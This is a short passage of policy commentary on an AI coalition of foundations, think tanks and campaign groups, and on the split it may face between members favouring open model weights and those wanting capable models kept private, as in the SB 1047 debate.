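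The coalition consists mainly of foundations, think tanks and campaign groups. Researchers from Mila and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative could add academic knowledge, but both institutions are better known for work on advanced AI than for work on the injustices AI causes today.

The coalition's members have not yet had to choose between their aims in public, but one of its programmes could force a choice because it proposes to help build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Some members may want open weights, while others may want to keep the most capable models private, as in the fight over SB 1047. If the coalition supports a law on releasing models, it will have to disappoint one group or write a rule that treats models differently according to what they can do.
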